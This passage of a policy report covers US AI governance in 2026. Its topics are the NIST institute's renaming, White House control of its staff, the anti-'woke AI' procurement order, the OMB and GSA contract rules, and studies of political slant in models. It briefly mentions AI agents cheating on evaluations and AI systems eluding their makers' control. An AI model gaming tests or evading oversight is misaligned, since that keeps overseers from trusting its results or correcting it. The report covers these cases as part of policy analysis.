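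The institute probably took its third name in the two weeks after the order. NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* by September 30, and Reuters was calling the institute CAISSI on October 12. The new name puts "Innovation" ahead of "Standards", but the institute's tasks did not change. In late November, its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeated Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It listed the same "demonstrable risks" and still omitted loss of control.

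Loss of control had meanwhile returned to the administration's agenda through a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed on the day of the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord followed reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. It refers to monitoring models' "alignment", the researchers' term for whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. This is AI safety in the narrow sense, and the Associated Press describes the accord as a "safety pact". However, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will check that they do it.

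The institute would be an obvious candidate for that job. It has done some related work, including a post on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Such cheating makes tests of a model's alignment harder to trust. The institute's official task list would allow it to go further, since by the fall of 2026 companies had reported enough misbehaving agents to make the risk "demonstrable".

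### Staff who answer to the White House

In October the White House moved to take closer control of the institute. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior officials would move from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

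On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked institute officials to report informally to one of the White House's offices. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of scientific advisers.

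Critics fear that political appointees could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that nonpartisan technical experts should make such policy. Others think the move could help, because a small, low-level office in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, while one backed by the president's advisers might get more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence over policy while losing the freedom to publish unwelcome results.

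The institute still makes some of its work public. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and on November 24 it opened a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, and measuring it is central to judging whether AI helps novices do dangerous things. The guide qualifies the Associated Press's statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". But it covers methods and doesn't report findings on any company's model, which members of Congress had asked about. The Associated Press compared the institute's work to car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The institute never had the power to set binding standards under any of its names, so its main way to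 put pressure on a company was to publish its findings.

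## The order against "woke AI" and the contract rules that carry it out

NIST can only advise AI companies, but federal agencies that buy from them can set conditions on their purchases. On July 23, 2025, the day the White House released the AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else. The order takes effect through contract terms, which agencies were still rewriting in the fall of 2026.

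### What Trump ordered

Trump's main target in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is DEI, which he calls "an existential threat to reliable AI" because it puts "preferred outcomes" ahead of truth. He defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model's output represents racial groups and the sexes, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

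This definition covers both misconduct, such as falsifying facts, which few people would defend, and topics such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers publish evidence on these topics, and a government analyst might need a model to summarize it.

Trump gives three examples without naming the models. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve images, but the order's binding part covers only language models.

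Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user has asked for them or they are "readily accessible" to that user.

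Under that exception, a model may write a one-sided speech about tariffs if the user asks for one. A developer may also build in a political judgment if users can readily see it. Trump told OMB to let vendors meet this condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), so the neutrality rule is partly a disclosure rule. The word "intentionally" further narrows the ban on built-in judgments, since a model can absorb a slant from its training data without anyone planning it. But the demand that models be neutral has no such limit, so a vendor could not be sure that an accidental slant was allowed.

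Trump also told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the system out of service.

When he announced the order, Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". NIST had cut "AI fairness" from its research agreement four months earlier, but Trump was using "fairness" to mean fairness between political views, not the equal treatment of people.

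### OMB's instructions to agencies

OMB issued its guidance, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but omits "such as DEI". Agencies must include the principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

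An agency must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such matters as training, known risks and test scores;
- resources that help people use the model properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies can ask for more information when the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that a model serving the public may qualify. They can request details such as system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests and any training done abroad. They can also ask about changes made to comply with regulations from any government other than the US federal government, which on its face includes American states. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

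OMB exempted national security systems from the memo but encouraged agencies to apply it to them where they can. Agencies also do not have to apply the memo to free, open-source models, but they should check these models against the principles before using them.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other agencies buy commercial products, so its contract terms affect much of the government. It published its first draft of AI terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. The draft restored DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma and omitted the exception for judgments that users ask for or can see. It also barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". This provision concerned AI safety more than ideology, since companies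 use such policies to prevent dangerous uses of their models. GSA's next draft dropped a requirement that models produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026).

The June draft was milder in most respects but stricter on neutrality. It required contractors to ensure that a system followed the principles, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes.

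GSA received more than 75 comments that summer. Many contractors resell or build on models that other companies train, and they objected that they could not control the result. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, said such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

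GSA then retreated. The table compares the three versions. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) is the source for the last one.

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In effect from October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
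| Ideology | No favoring of "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | No "partisan or ideological judgments" | No explicit ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays, with a cap on liability | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

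The cap can make the financial threat very small. OpenAI's 2025 deal with the government cost $1, so a cap of a quarter of the price would be 25 cents. Losing federal business, or the publicity around losing it, would hurt a large vendor far more.

GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature. It also protects government data and requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that makes a model's output more biased or weakens its safety guardrails.

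GSA cut its list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to those principles on request. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, who welcomed the cuts and said they reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But GSA could not repeal the president's order. An agency that buys through GSA must still follow M-26-04 and may need its own terms.

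The Pentagon issued such terms on October 20, 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for updated policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior contracting official told the military services that compliance was mandatory and gave them templates for solicitations and contracts. Each service or agency can adapt the language to the risk of a purchase. The guidance probably matters most for ordinary office and business software, because OMB's exemption covers many of the military's more sensitive systems.

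### What happens when an agency buys a chatbot

The Department of Energy has its own contract clause, which could apply if it hired a company to provide a chatbot that answers the public's questions about energy policy. The clause is in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of instructions to the department's contracting officers.

The vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, a description of the chatbot's abilities and known risks, a data card, and instructions for users. It must also test the chatbot for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and summarize the results if the department asks. The department can also request system prompts that materially affect the chatbot's behavior, red-teaming results, and records of "bias and fairness testing".

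Now suppose that a user asks whether the government should subsidize nuclear power and gets an answer that argues only one side. The user can report this to the vendor, which sorts the complaints and sends the department periodic summaries on request. But the department judges whether the vendor has broken the contract. A single lopsided answer would probably not be enough, because the duty to fix bias applies to "material instances of systematic bias". If the department found a pattern, it could act in stages:

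1. It sends the vendor a written notice of noncompliance.
2. The vendor corrects the problem at its own expense within a set period, for example by changing the system prompt and testing again.
3. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the chatbot's functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract.

The department's clause has no express term on decommissioning costs, although Trump told agencies to include one in every new contract for a language model. A vendor could contest a termination through the ordinary procedures for contract disputes. The order gives the public no enforceable rights, so a user could not sue under it.

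The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that, under GSA's March draft, the government might treat a company's demographic bias testing as prohibited ideological content. But the Energy Department requires such testing under the same executive order, and its letter defines responsible AI as "fair, accountable, transparent, robust, and beneficial to society".

### No known contract lost

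No agency appears to have publicly refused or ended a contract on these grounds by early December 2026. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but as of March the administration had yet to impose any, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026).

In early 2026, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links the order to a dispute over letting the government use the models for "all lawful purposes", a separate issue from political neutrality.

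The order may have had an effect even though there is no public case. An agency can quietly choose another bidder, and a vendor can adjust its model before it bids.

### Can the government define neutrality?

In August 2026 EPIC and three other groups told GSA that terms such as "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" gave developers nothing to measure and gave officials wide discretion. Even with more precise terms, someone would have to decide which questions are still open. A neutral answer about the right level of immigration would present several views, but giving equal weight to the claim that vaccines cause autism would violate the truth-seeking principle. On subjects such as climate change, the decision about what is still open is politically contested.

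The administration's best reply is that the order does not require a perfect definition. Trump told OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors take different approaches. An agency can also compare a model's responses to matched requests from opposing sides, without deciding who is right. This reduces the political judgment involved, but someone still has to choose the topics and decide which requests are equivalent.

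Critics also say the order favors a viewpoint. DEI is the only "dogma" it names, and all three of its examples of biased AI output offend conservatives. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". A defender can answer that Trump named the bias he thought models had, and that the order's principles forbid partisan judgments of any kind. The Energy Department's clause is even-handed as written, since it forbids favoring or disfavoring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint".

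The administration's treatment of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better test than the text. A coalition that included Hickok's organization warned OMB that Grok had produced claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust-denial talking points. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of either principle. The evidence of favoritism would be stronger if agencies had punished another vendor for a left-wing slant, but so far they don't seem to have punished anyone.

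### Private speech and self-assessment

The free-speech objection starts from the fact that developers choose how their models discuss politics. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but less freedom to use money to control what people say elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied private groups federal money for fighting AIDS unless they adopted a policy against prostitution.

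Trump's order applies only to models that agencies buy, and he wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market. But companies usually sell versions of one underlying model to all their customers, and training a separate one for the government would be expensive. EPIC fears that developers will instead change their models to suit whichever administration is in power. A vendor can limit the effect on other customers by giving its government version a separate system prompt, but only if officials accept that as sufficient. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that GSA's final clause leaves "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the drafts did, but still lets an official try to coerce a vendor.

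Hickok, by contrast, worries that the rules require too little of vendors. OMB lets companies supply their own test results and doesn't specify how detailed a model card must be. The card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". User complaints may also go only to the company, which has an interest in dismissing them. Hickok wants independent evaluations, which OMB's general memo on buying AI already calls for.

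GSA's clause partly does this by letting the government run its own automated tests. But in the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops a vendor from training a model to pass, but it also makes it hard for anyone, including the vendor, to check whether the test is politically fair. An independent evaluator with published methods would address both complaints better than either the vendor or an agency testing in private.

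### What tests of political slant measure

Research gives some support to the administration's belief that models lean left. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, collecting about 180,000 assessments. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Democrats often saw the slant too. Respondents found the answers less slanted when the researchers told the models to be neutral, which suggests that vendors can do much to reduce perceived slant with a system prompt alone. But the study measures perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who disputes the facts.

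Anthropic used the paired-prompt method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair were for similar help, but from opposing political positions. A grader model judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and engaged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

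Anthropic tested its own product and used its own model as the main grader, so the small gaps between the top scores mean little. Grok's high score also shows the limits of the method, since a model can treat paired requests alike and still make the kind of false claims that Hickok's coalition reported.

Neither study would detect discrimination in hiring. Suppose an agency uses a model to screen equally qualified applicants, and it passes 60 of every 100 men but only 40 of every 100 women because it marks people down for career breaks. The same model could write equally good essays for and against affirmative action, so an auditor would have to compare the screening results for men and women to find the problem. The order's ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments would not obviously cover this case. The Energy Department's demand for demographic testing could catch it. Under GSA's clause,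 officials who test a model for "bias" could find it only if they chose to look for it.
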